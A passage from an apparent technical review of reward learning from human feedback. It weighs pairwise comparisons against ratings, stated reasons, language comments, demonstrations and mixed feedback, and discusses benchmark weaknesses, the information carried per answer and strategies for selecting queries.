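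The explanation involves both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic about situations missing from the recordings, so the agent learns to remain in familiar ones for as long as possible. Recordings of a hopping robot typically stop when it falls, so the long ones show successful hopping. To stay within the data, the agent has to keep hopping, whatever its reward is. Li and colleagues demonstrate this on a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid, where recordings stop as soon as the agent touches lava. A pessimistic algorithm finds the key with any of the three wrong rewards, while plain copying fails. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings in 2017 because they reveal the goal, but the stored data used here contains them.

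This affects how to read published gains. Shin and colleagues tested five ways of choosing queries and reported the agents' scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an agent with the true reward gets 100. On the medium-skill runner data, the learned rewards scored between 94.4 and 103.0. The constant reward in the table scores about 97 on the same scale, so such a result can't show that the reward model learned anything from the comparisons. The lower scores on the medium maze, between 44.4 and 86.4, are much better evidence of learning, because both uninformative rewards did worse than a random policy there.

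If rewards of zero are nearly good enough on a benchmark, then rewards learned from comparisons, ratings or demonstrations will all look nearly good enough too, and the benchmark can't show which kind of feedback is best. Comparisons could keep their lead on such tasks even if they were worse. This criticism doesn't extend to the 2017 experiment or to B-Pref, because their agents collect their own experience during training, and such agents are usually very sensitive to a wrong reward.

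Researchers have partly corrected the problem. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tries zero, random and reversed rewards on each dataset and considers the dataset unsuitable if they do well. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* also uses datasets on which random or constant rewards fail. Both still compute the simulated labellers' answers from the true reward. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* still uses D4RL's walking and running robots and justifies the choice by its similarity to past work. But it also checks how closely the learned rewards correlate with the true ones, which can expose a useless reward model even when the agent performs well.

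Shin and colleagues themselves built tasks in which copying can't succeed, because no recording shows the whole behaviour. In one, a ball has to circle a maze anticlockwise, although the data contain only trips between random points. In a small study, all six participants managed to teach the circling. On the medium maze, the best method scored 122.6 with their answers, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. Better tests of comparisons are therefore possible, and a small study is enough to include people in them.

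### How much precedent can explain

A count that Wirth and colleagues published in 2017 shows that trajectory comparisons were already more common than comparisons of states and actions before that year's experiment could have had any influence. The count doesn't settle whether, without the experiment, researchers would have preferred trajectory comparisons to ratings.

The method also worked with real people. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm trained most of the robots nearly as well as the true reward did, at a price any laboratory could afford. So researchers had a good reason to copy the method even if they never meant to use a simulated labeller. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how artificial intelligence companies soon adopted it for language models too.

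The ease of simulating labellers doesn't favour comparisons over ratings either. A program that can add up the hidden reward of two clips can just as easily report one of the totals, as the 2017 team's did when it gave exact scores. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulates six kinds of feedback from the same hidden reward. For ratings, it divides the range of returns in a sample of clips into ten equal parts and grades each clip from one to ten. This requires a few decisions that comparisons don't, such as how many grades to use and where to put the boundaries. But a simulated rater never changes its standards, so simulation hides the main weakness of human ratings and, if anything, should have favoured ratings.

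Demonstrations and corrections were harder to simulate, because the researchers first had to train expert agents that could show the right behaviour. Comparisons may therefore have overtaken demonstrations in this kind of research partly because they are easier to simulate, but this explains little about why they are used more than ratings. The same paper notes that researchers have so far simulated mainly preferences, although its own software shows that they could have simulated many other kinds of feedback.

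Kharyal and colleagues tested a rating method with simulated grades, and it matched or beat existing comparison methods on standard robot tasks. Researchers can therefore put ratings through the same tests, though they may have to do extra work first, as Muslimani and Taylor's experiments illustrate. Their method starts by training a reward model to give random behaviour low rewards, and it works with either ratings or comparisons. They tested it with four existing comparison algorithms on nine tasks, but with ratings on only three tasks. For ratings, they used a version of PEBBLE that had been converted from comparisons to scores.

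The researchers concentrated on comparisons because these can take people less time than ratings. It is doubtful that comparisons are faster than simple ratings, since participants in White and colleagues' study rated clips faster than they compared them. Path dependence could explain why there are four ready-made comparison algorithms and only one converted rating algorithm. But researchers would also have written more comparison algorithms if comparisons were better, so we can't tell from the imbalance alone which explanation is right.

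## The case for richer feedback: ratings, reasons, language and mixtures

If researchers rely on comparisons partly out of habit, other kinds of feedback should do at least as well once they're properly tested. Critics expect them to do better, because someone who picks one of two backflip clips hasn't told the program why they prefer it, by how much, or what the robot should do differently next time.

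A comparison leaves out the person's reason for choosing, which matters most when each clip is better in a different way. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one clip the arm grabs the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses a spatula but drops the toast. Whichever clip a person picks, the choice gives the program no way to determine whether hygiene or the dropped toast decided it.

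### Six kinds of feedback from one hidden reward

Metz and colleagues tested the critics' expectation in their 2025 paper, which simulated six kinds of feedback from the same hidden reward. Four are familiar: ratings from one to ten, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two, descriptions and descriptive preferences, apply to types of situation rather than stretches of behaviour. To produce a description, the program groups similar state-action pairs into a cluster and reports the cluster's average reward, much as a person might say that landing on bent knees is worth eight points. A descriptive preference records which of two clusters has the higher average.

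The tests covered ten environments: six simulated bodies such as a runner, a swimmer and a humanoid, one robot arm, and three driving tasks. For each environment, the researchers collected 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from agents at different stages of training. For the two descriptive kinds of feedback, they used 10,000 clusters instead. They fitted a separate reward model to each kind of feedback, froze it, and trained new agents on it. They did this with five datasets per environment.

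Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and Metz and colleagues conclude that this challenges the "presumed superiority" of comparisons. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best for the swimmer. In three environments, some of the learned rewards produced agents as good as the experts. For the swimmer and the four-legged Ant, the learned rewards fell well short of the true reward.

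The researchers then added noise to the hidden rewards before computing the feedback, so a comparison was more likely to come out wrong if the two clips had similar rewards. Many simulations instead reverse answers at random. Descriptions held up best, while the reward models fitted to ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially those trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise makes the model rely less on pairs that hardly differ, which would fit the earlier finding in B-Pref that agents can learn more from a labeller who calls close pairs a tie.

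An accurate reward model didn't reliably produce a good agent. For Ant, agents did poorly even though the learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward. For the humanoid, some agents came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated only weakly with the true one, particularly rewards learned from demonstrations. So a kind of feedback that gives more accurate rewards doesn't necessarily train better agents, and many papers on richer feedback report mainly accuracy.

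The success of descriptions is less impressive than it looks. A simulated description gives the average reward for a particular kind of step, so the program has little credit assignment to do. To give the same feedback, a person would have to put a number on thousands of combinations of joint angles and motor forces, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect.

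The experiment also didn't account for human effort. At the pace of White's participants, 10,000 comparisons would take about 19 hours, whereas people in the 2017 experiment gave 700 answers for each robot task. With 10,000 answers, the amount of information in each one matters less. The simulated ratings also couldn't drift. The results are good evidence against the idea that reward models inherently learn better from comparisons, but they don't show whether comparisons are easier for people.

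### Crediting the wrong feature

A reward model can give credit to a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour, even when every choice it was trained on is correct. This error is called causal confusion. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) cites Tien and colleagues (2023) for the finding that reward models often rely on such features when the training comparisons contain them.

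Their example is a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold some toys. In every training pair, one clip shows the arm with a large red box and the other with a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large box. Suppose the reward model adds a points for a large box and b points for a red one. The rewards for the two clips then differ by a + b. If a + b = 4, the model predicts the person's choice with 98% confidence, whether a = 4 and b = 0 or a = 1 and b = 3.

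The difference shows when the colours are swapped. A large blue box scores a and a small red one scores b. With a = 4 and b = 0, the model still gives the large box a 98% chance of being preferred. With a = 1 and b = 3, it gives the large box only 12%, and a robot trained on this reward would choose the small red box.

More comparisons of the same sort wouldn't help, and neither would ratings, because a high grade for the large red box and a low grade for the small blue one could equally reflect a preference for size or for colour. Causal confusion can therefore affect ratings as well as comparisons. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would largely fix it, but the designer would need to suspect that colour was the problem.

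Hwang and colleagues instead ask the person for a reason, such as "because the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses it as follows.

1. A pretrained language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each clip into a vector φ.
2. The program splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ, which is (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and a remainder at right angles to it.
3. The clip's total reward splits in the same way, into an amount that the reason accounts for and an amount that it doesn't.
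4. Training applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to the first amount alone. The stricter version of the method also penalises any difference between the two clips in the second amount, so colour can't explain the choice.

The researchers tested this on simulated robot arms that had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and blue in the other two. After training, they swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model scored the correct clip higher (guessing would score 50%). In a further test, the preferred clips had a different background colour from the others. The table compares ordinary comparisons from one task, ordinary comparisons from several tasks together, and the stricter version of ReCouPLe.

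| Test after the swap | One task | Several tasks | Several tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up larger cube, numerical input | 54% | 71% | 77% |
| Pull larger cube, numerical input | 87% | 91% | 86% |
| Pick up larger cube, camera images | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Pull larger cube, camera images | 5% | 59% | 98% |
| Push, background swapped | 23% | 37% | 71% |
| Push past a wall, background swapped | 11% | 23% | 76% |

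With camera images, the model trained on one task chose the wrong cube about 95% of the time in the pulling task. Adding reasons almost eliminated the problem there, but made little difference or slightly hurt when the input was numerical. Part of the improvement came from combining tasks in which different colours went with the larger cube, which doesn't require reasons. A looser version of the method, which allows the clips to differ in other ways, did better on the swapped backgrounds, with 79% and 90%.

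People wouldn't have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, accuracy on picking up the larger cube was still 78%, versus 54% with ordinary comparisons. Varying the wording of the reasons helped slightly. Reasons helped less on a task the model had never seen, raising accuracy from 55% to 66%.

But a program wrote all the reasons, and in the cube tasks it always gave the true one. Real people may not know why they prefer a clip. Most participants in the preliminary FARPLS study hadn't settled on criteria that would cover new situations, and some neglected features that were plainly visible. If someone gives a reason that doesn't explain their preference, ReCouPLe will still force the reward to fit it. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

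### How much better?

The simplest addition to a comparison is how strongly the person prefers one trajectory to the other. People can show this with a slider, as in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* by Wilde and colleagues. Kharyal and colleagues report that such graded answers have outperformed plain choices.

The standard calculation can use graded answers with hardly any change. Suppose the model predicts that a person will choose clip A with probability 0.731. A plain choice of A sets the target to 1, so training pushes the two clips' scores further apart. If the person instead moves a slider to "slightly better", a designer might set the target to 0.6. That is below the model's prediction, so training pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.131, even though the person chose A. With "much better" and a target of 0.9, training pushes the scores apart with a strength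 of 0.169.

The slider shares some of the problems of ratings, because people may disagree about what "slightly" means. But the rater still sees both clips, so an hour of watching bad flips should affect the answer less than it would a grade for a single clip.

Kharyal and colleagues keep ratings but use only their order. Their algorithm, R4, compares each clip's rank by predicted return with its grade. For example, suppose three clips have the grades 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference, (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses a smoothed version that changes gradually with the predicted returns.

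This rating method makes no assumption about how far apart the grades are. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the rater makes no mistakes and the ranking is accurate, the loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that rank every clip above all clips with lower grades. An earlier rating method pulls each clip's return towards the middle of its grade, which can rule out the rater's true reward function.

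In simulations on six robot tasks, R4 learned faster than the earlier rating method and three algorithms that learn from comparisons on three tasks, and reached higher final returns on four. Each algorithm received the same number of answers. A person would have had to watch twice as many clips to give the comparisons, so the set-up didn't favour ratings by giving them more viewing time. R4 did have its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own way of choosing clips, but when the researchers removed both in three tasks, it performed about as well in two of them.

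Part of R4's success may come from the many comparisons that a set of ratings implies. If a person spreads 100 clips evenly over five grades, every clip outranks all the clips in lower grades, which gives 4,000 ordered pairs, whereas 100 separate comparisons would order only 100 pairs directly. The 4,000 pairs are far from independent, because each clip appears in 80 of them, and one badly misplaced clip can put dozens in the wrong order. R4 also discards part of what critics want from ratings. It learns that a "good" clip beats a "bad" one, but not by how much, and when clips are equally long, adding a constant to all their scores would leave its loss unchanged.

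Human ratings were a harder test for R4 than simulated ones, because raters often gave different grades to clips with similar true returns, and some used a grade only once. R4 still beat the earlier rating method on both tasks in the human study, and did only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. The study collected no human comparisons, so only the simulations support the claim that R4 can outperform learning from comparisons.

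### Telling the robot what to change

A person can use language to say what the robot should do instead. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a person sees one trajectory and gives a comment such as "move farther from the stove".

Before any user is involved, the researchers train one network on trajectories and another on sentences so that both produce vectors in the same space. Each training example combines a pair of trajectories with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. If the second is faster, the sentence might be "move faster", whether or not anyone wants more speed. Training aligns the sentence's vector with the difference between the trajectories' vectors.

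When a user comments on a trajectory, the program adds the comment's vector to the trajectory's vector. The sum represents an imaginary improved trajectory, which the robot never has to perform. The program then fits the reward with the Bradley-Terry model, as if the user had preferred the imaginary trajectory to the real one. It gets more comparisons from the same comment by assuming that the user mentioned the most useful change, and therefore treating the imaginary trajectory as better than those that other comments would have produced.

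Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person answered 20 queries with comments and 20 with comparisons, and half of them started with comments. After every five queries, they rated the best trajectory according to the reward learned so far. These ratings were significantly better overall with comments. People also scored comments 23.9% higher on average in a survey about things like how quickly the robot adapted and how much they trusted it.

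Comments also took 11.3% less time per query, including the typing, probably because people watched one video instead of two. Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the speed of language feedback, and only one with the speed of comparisons. Yet eight found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient. Response times also varied more with language, since some trajectories needed more thought.

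The time saved doesn't account for preparation. For this one kitchen scene, the team recorded 321 trajectories and assembled 496 sentences before the study began, and the system can't handle comments about objects missing from those data. A laboratory with a new task could start collecting comparisons the same day. Language would be more attractive if one trained model worked for many robots and scenes, but Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each setting.

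### One comparison for each quality

Torne and colleagues keep the two recordings side by side but let annotators choose the criteria for comparing them. An annotator might name speed, hygiene and careful placement, then pick a winner for each. In the toast example, one recording can win on hygiene and the other on not dropping the toast. An ordinary interface needs a "cannot compare" button for such pairs.

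The reward model receives a trajectory along with the name of a quality, such as speed, and gives a separate score for each quality. It learns these scores with the Bradley-Terry loss. Because the names are ordinary words, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same. The robot's policy then trains on recorded behaviour labelled with all the scores, so an operator can later request, for example, high speed and high care.

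The researchers tested the method on four real tasks: putting a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. With 20 trials per method on each task, it beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. One alternative trained the robot in the same way but on a single overall preference.

Naming separate qualities helped less consistently in the simulations. When the robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order, it succeeded 84% of the time with separate qualities and 79% with the same number of overall judgements, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure. In another task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the recordings showed fast movements only to the left-hand peg. Separate qualities helped a lot in this task because the robot could combine "right-hand peg" with "fast". Throughput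 was 1.19 with them and 0.73 without.

How the policy uses the scores matters just as much. When the researchers averaged the qualities into one number and trained the policy by another method, success on the two-object task dropped to 18%. That is far below the result for overall preferences, so detailed labels don't guarantee a better robot.

For the toast task, annotators gave 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, using 41 different names for what they were judging. While the robot was learning to fold shorts, an annotator first judged whether each fold happened at all, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. The names record this change in standards, which overall preferences alone would not show.

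Each label took about half as long as an overall preference, mainly because annotators could give several labels after one viewing. But they gave about five labels per pair of toast recordings, so if each label was similarly quick on that task, a pair took roughly two and a half times as long as an overall preference would have. Labels for separate qualities also don't show how to trade speed against care, whereas an overall preference gives some evidence about this. Someone has to settle the trade-off when choosing which scores to request from the robot, and Torne and colleagues list the choice of suitable values as an unsolved problem.

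### Demonstrations combined with comparisons

Researchers can also combine comparisons with other feedback. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes the standard mixture, in which the program first learns from demonstrations and then refines the result with comparisons. It cites Ibarz and colleagues, who combined the two for Atari games in 2018, and Bıyık and colleagues, who did so for robots in 2022.

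The order makes sense for the backflip. An untrained robot just falls over, so people can only compare different falls. If someone first steers it through a rough flip, the reward model starts with a rough estimate of the goal, and comparisons can then train it to score clean landings higher. Jeon and colleagues also found the two kinds of feedback most informative when given in this order.

Training in two stages has a cost, as Brown and colleagues point out. The reward model may forget what only the demonstrations could teach, or the agent may never make use of it. Their own algorithm, LEOPARD, therefore learns from everything throughout. It treats a demonstration as better than anything the agent has done so far, and a failed demonstration as worse. For a demonstration with total reward R(D), the likelihood is

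P = exp R(D) / (exp R(D) + Σ exp R(A))

where the sum runs over the agent's own trajectories. If the demonstration scores 2 and two attempts by the agent score 1 and 0, P is about 0.67. With only the better attempt in the sum, P would be 0.731, exactly as in an ordinary comparison.

LEOPARD clearly outperformed the two-stage method on all four simulated tasks in the paper, using computed answers and demonstrations from trained agents. When Brown and colleagues kept the overall amount of feedback roughly constant, no mixture was best on every task, though demonstrations with comparisons did consistently well. Demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons on one, and a mixture that included failed demonstrations on another.

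*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) examined what each kind of feedback leaves undetermined, using a model that estimates the reward for every state and action and the uncertainty of each estimate. In a small grid world, demonstrations made the uncertainty low along the expert's path but left it high in most other places. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but sometimes led to high reward estimates for places the agent merely passed through often. Ratings reliably identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings. Signals to stop the agent marked places to avoid without showing where to go. With all four kinds of feedback together, the model closely reconstructed the true reward.

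MAVRL gives each kind of feedback its own formula for how likely a person's response is under a given reward, rather than converting everything into comparisons. Training adds up the logarithms of these likelihoods. A demonstration counts as a series of choices between actions, in which better long-term results make an action more likely. For ratings, the formula places thresholds between the grades. If the threshold for "good" is 2 and a clip's total is 3, the probability of a "good" is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1%, the same as the probability of preferring the clip to another with a total of 2. A rating is therefore like a comparison with an unseen clip on the boundary between two grades. If the rater's standards drift, that clip changes and the program doesn't detect it.

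The full mixture gave the best or nearly the best agents in four of six environments, while comparisons alone were fairly weak. In a simulated moon landing, demonstrations alone did best, scoring 115.7 on a scale where 100 is the result of training on the true reward. The mixture method also did much better than fitting separate reward models and averaging them. When Metz and colleagues tried such averaging with their six kinds of feedback, it matched the best single kind for one running robot but did no better than the average kind for a walking robot.

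A mixture usually contains more feedback in total, which could explain its success. Baur and colleagues checked this by giving every combination the same number of answers. In the control tasks, mixtures matched or beat the best single kind of feedback. In the grid worlds, one well-chosen kind often did better than a mixture.

Mixtures also protected against misleading feedback, except when the demonstrations were corrupted. When the researchers corrupted the comparisons, ratings or stop signals in two of the grid worlds, the mixture kept at least 90% of its performance, while models that relied on a single corrupted kind of feedback sometimes kept as little as 10%. With corrupted demonstrations, the mixture kept only 38% to 50%. This is a concern in robotics, because people often can't perform the task well themselves, and a clumsy demonstration can do more harm than a mistaken choice between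 clips.

### What defenders of comparisons can answer

Defenders of comparisons can point out that most of these methods still use them somewhere. Metz and colleagues fitted four of their six kinds of feedback with a pairwise loss: comparisons, descriptive preferences, corrections paired with the original behaviour, and demonstrations paired with random behaviour. ReCouPLe adds a reason to a choice, the kitchen robot system converted comments into imaginary pairs, and Torne's annotators repeatedly chose a winner.

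This is a good defence of the pairwise loss, but a weaker defence of asking people to compare two trajectories. A person who types "move farther from the stove" has watched one video and made no comparison, even if the program later turns the comment into a pair. Researchers can also fit ratings without a pairwise loss, as in MAVRL and R4.

The objection that richer feedback is harder to collect is stronger. Demonstrations require skill, reasons have to be true, and language needs training data from the same scene. Most of the experiments above avoided these difficulties by using computed feedback. Research on comparisons has also done too little testing with people, though. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of papers from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-based algorithms on people other than themselves.

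A theoretical result also supports comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops as comparisons between trajectories. It assumes that people make no mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible weights. With unlimited feedback of one kind, direct comparisons rule out the most. They can rank two mediocre attempts, whereas demonstrations can show only that the best behaviour beats the alternatives.

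With only five queries of each kind, the result reverses. Demonstrations rule out the most weights, because one demonstration shows that the expert's choice beat many alternatives, while a comparison shows only that one option beat another. People answer a limited number of queries, so the smaller number is closer to practice. But Larian and colleagues used the same number of queries for each kind of feedback, and a person may need much longer to perform five backflips with a controller than to compare five pairs of clips.

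## How much a minute of comparing teaches

A comparison is quick, but it gives at most one bit of information. People who pay labellers or teach their own robots need to know how much the program learns per minute of human time. Most researchers count labels instead, but a method that needs half as many labels saves no time if each label takes twice as long.

### The most an answer can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If a person can give n different answers, one answer carries at most log₂ n bits. Watching clips takes much of a labeller's time, so the table also shows each maximum divided by the number of clips.

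| Question | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits | Bits per clip watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two clips is better? | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The same, with an "equal" button | 3 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Is this clip good or bad? | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How good is this clip, from one to ten? | 10 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Which of four clips is best? | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| What is the order of four clips, from best to worst? | 24 | 4.58 | 1.15 |

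Comparisons do badly on this measure. Rating a clip out of ten could take three times as long as comparing two clips and still have a higher limit on the information gained per minute. Even good-or-bad ratings, the simplest kind, do better, since White's participants gave about 14 of them a minute but fewer than nine comparisons.

Ranking clips is more efficient than comparing them in separate pairs, mainly because it takes less viewing. Sorting four clips two at a time can take five comparisons, since the clips have 24 possible orders and four comparisons can distinguish only 16. Five comparisons require ten viewings, while someone who ranks the clips directly may need to watch each only once, if they can remember them all.

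Real answers carry much less than the ceiling, partly because people make mistakes. If a person picks the wrong clip with probability e, and either clip was equally likely to be the better one, the answer carries 1 − H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If one answer in ten is wrong, a comparison carries 0.53 bits. Ratings lose information too. If a rater is equally likely to give the right grade, the one above or the one below, a rating out of ten carries about 1.7 bits. If an untrained robot collapses in most clips, so that nine in ten get a one and the rest get a two, each rating carries at most 0.47 bits.

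The FARPLS study of robot videos allows a rough estimate for real people. Users of its ordinary interface changed 21% of their answers when a pair came up again. If their errors were independent, they were wrong about 12% of the time, and each answer carried about 0.47 bits. Users of the improved interface were more consistent, changing only 11% of their answers, which gives about 0.68 bits an answer on the same assumption. But they took longer over each pair, so both groups gave roughly 2.5 bits a minute.

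A comparison also teaches less when its answer is predictable. If the reward model is 95% confident of an answer, and that confidence is justified, the answer carries only 0.29 bits on average. Similarly, a ranking of four clips implies six comparisons, but three of these follow from the other three, so the six labels carry less information than six independent answers.

A program can also learn the wrong thing from a correct answer. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) simulated 500 people who each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then ten preferences. When an existing method's reward function lacked one of the task's three features, the method got worse with each extra preference, because it treated answers about the missing feature as answers about the other two.

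### Choosing which pair to show

Many pairs yield little information when compared, so a program can try to pick the useful ones before anyone spends time on them. The 2017 method picks pairs on which several reward models disagree.

1. The program trains each model on its own random sample of the answers so far. It draws the samples with replacement, so a sample can contain some answers twice and miss others.
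2. It draws a large batch of candidate pairs from the stored clips.
3. Each model predicts the probability that the person will prefer the left clip.
4. The program shows the person the pairs on which these predictions vary most.

Suppose three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair of backflip clips, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. The variance is 0.107 for the first pair and zero for the second, so the program asks about the first. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) also tried entropy sampling, which picks pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half. This rule ranks the two pairs equally if it uses the models' average prediction, which is 0.5 for both. But the models may agree on 0.5 because the clips in the second pair are equally good, and then the person would be choosing between them at random.

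Expected information gain makes this distinction explicit. For models that are all equally plausible, it is

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The first term measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the answer. The second measures the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if their reward function were known. The gain is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits for the disputed pair and 1 − 1 = 0 for the tied pair. Under this rule, the best question is one whose answer the program can't predict but the person can give confidently.

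Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) chose queries this way in *Asking Easy Questions* because robots that ask difficult questions can frustrate people. They report in the abstract that the questions were easier and the robot learned the reward faster in simulations and a user study. The method also determines when further questions would be redundant or not worth asking.

Sadigh and colleagues had used a different rule, volume removal, in 2017. The robot gives each of many candidate reward functions a weight. After each answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate had assigned to that answer. The rule picks the question guaranteed to remove the most total weight, whichever answer the person gives. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proved that a question comparing identical clips always maximises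 this guaranteed reduction. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer removes half the total weight, the most that any question can guarantee. But all the weights shrink equally, so the robot learns nothing.

Some researchers still recommend spending more effort on pairs that are hard to judge. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) allocates comparisons in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one option beats the other. This value is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.09 for a pair with p = 0.9, so the even pair gets almost three times as many comparisons. This makes sense for deciding which of two options wins more often, since a few answers are enough when one is clearly better. It suits a single person teaching a backflip less well, because asking them again about two equally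 good flips teaches little and tries their patience.

*Here's What I've Learned* (2022) warns that people may find the most informative questions arbitrary and misleading. One remedy is to explain the questions. In the user study of *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot carrying coffee was uncertain how to treat one feature, such as its distance from a laptop, and some of its queries came with an explanation to guide the person's response.

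Selection can also reduce waiting. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects many pairs of trajectories before requesting any labels, then picks a set that covers different directions of uncertainty in the reward. Several people can label the set in parallel, and the agent doesn't have to stop for an answer after every step. This shortens the project, but each label still takes as much human time.

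### When chosen pairs beat random ones

Choosing which pairs to compare, rather than picking them at random, has had mixed results. Lee and colleagues found that both disagreement and entropy sampling beat random pairs on a four-legged robot, but not on a simpler two-legged walker or a running robot. Results were also mixed in B-Pref and the 2017 experiment.

One reason may be that a program needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty to choose queries well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared chosen and random queries for five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Chosen queries led to clearly better predictions of preferences with three of them, including an ensemble of separately trained networks. With dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network, chosen queries did no better than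 random ones. The paper's own method did about equally well with either.

Research on language models gives random selection more support. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a two-stage rule that selects for uncertainty and then filters pairs by their difference in reward. With the same budget, the rule improved little, if at all, on random choice. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), some established selection rules did worse than random. They found pairs of good responses, as designed, but the responses in each pair were too similar for a model to learn much from the choice. Rules that favored pairs with a clear gap in quality did better.

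These experiments mostly measure learning per label, but selection could look worse per minute. A program that selects uncertain pairs may pick clips that look nearly the same, and White's participants took longest over such pairs. If selection cuts the number of queries by a third but each takes 50% longer, the person spends as much time as before. Choosing queries by information gain partly avoids this because it favors questions the person can answer confidently, though even a confident answer can take a long time if the difference only shows at the end of the clip.

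### Getting more from the same answers

A more promising approach is to leave the question alone and make better use of the reply. An untrained robot mostly twitches and falls, so early comparisons say little about the goal. In PEBBLE, the agent therefore practises before anyone watches. During this unsupervised pretraining, it earns an artificial reward for each state s it reaches:

r = log ‖s − s_k‖

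where s_k is the k-th nearest state among those it has already visited. Unfamiliar states are far from their neighbours and earn more, so the robot learns to move in varied ways. The clips then differ in more meaningful respects when the person starts comparing them.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Whenever new answers change the reward model, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step, and the agent can train on all of them again. Christiano's team had used algorithms that learn only from the current policy's recent behaviour. These need far more practice, and the person may have to keep answering throughout.

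With 1,400 answers from a program, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on three simulated robots. Lee and colleagues gave an updated version of the 2017 method at least as many answers, but it couldn't match its own counterpart trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards greatly improved performance, and pretraining improved it further. PEBBLE also learned more per answer from longer clips than from single steps, though a person would need more time to watch the clips.

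The researchers then answered the queries themselves, watching one-second clips for no more than an hour per task. They taught a robot to swing a pole with 50 answers, a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and the one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50. Christiano's team had needed 900 answers for its backflip. However, the two backflips were not scored on a common measure, and people who know the algorithm may answer its queries better than contractors.

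*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two more techniques to PEBBLE. In pseudo-labelling, the reward model predicts the answers for pairs that nobody has compared. If it gives one clip a probability above a threshold of 99% or 99.9%, the program treats the prediction as a person's answer. In temporal cropping, the program cuts a shorter piece from each clip in a labelled pair and keeps the original answer. The two pieces are the same length but can start at different points.

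Neither technique adds information from the person. Pseudo-labels train the model on its own predictions, which helps if they're right and reinforces the error if they're wrong. Cropping assumes that the person's preference would stay the same after a small cut. That usually seems safe for a walking robot, whose steps all look similar, but a cut could remove the landing that made someone prefer one backflip.

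Both techniques worked well in simulation. On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 answers to match training on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. A program gave all the answers without mistakes, which is the easiest case for pseudo-labels. Park and colleagues describe budgets of 100 and 1,000 queries as a few minutes of human work. At four seconds an answer, 100 queries take about seven minutes, but 1,000 take more than an hour.

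Another way to need fewer answers on a new task is to reuse answers from earlier ones. Few-shot preference learning, developed by Hejna and colleagues, trains a reward model on several tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *PrefO2O* that the original method assumes roughly ten thousand labels spread over ten tasks, and then needs hundreds or thousands more for the new task. When they gave it 100 labels for each earlier task and 100 for the new one, it performed poorly.

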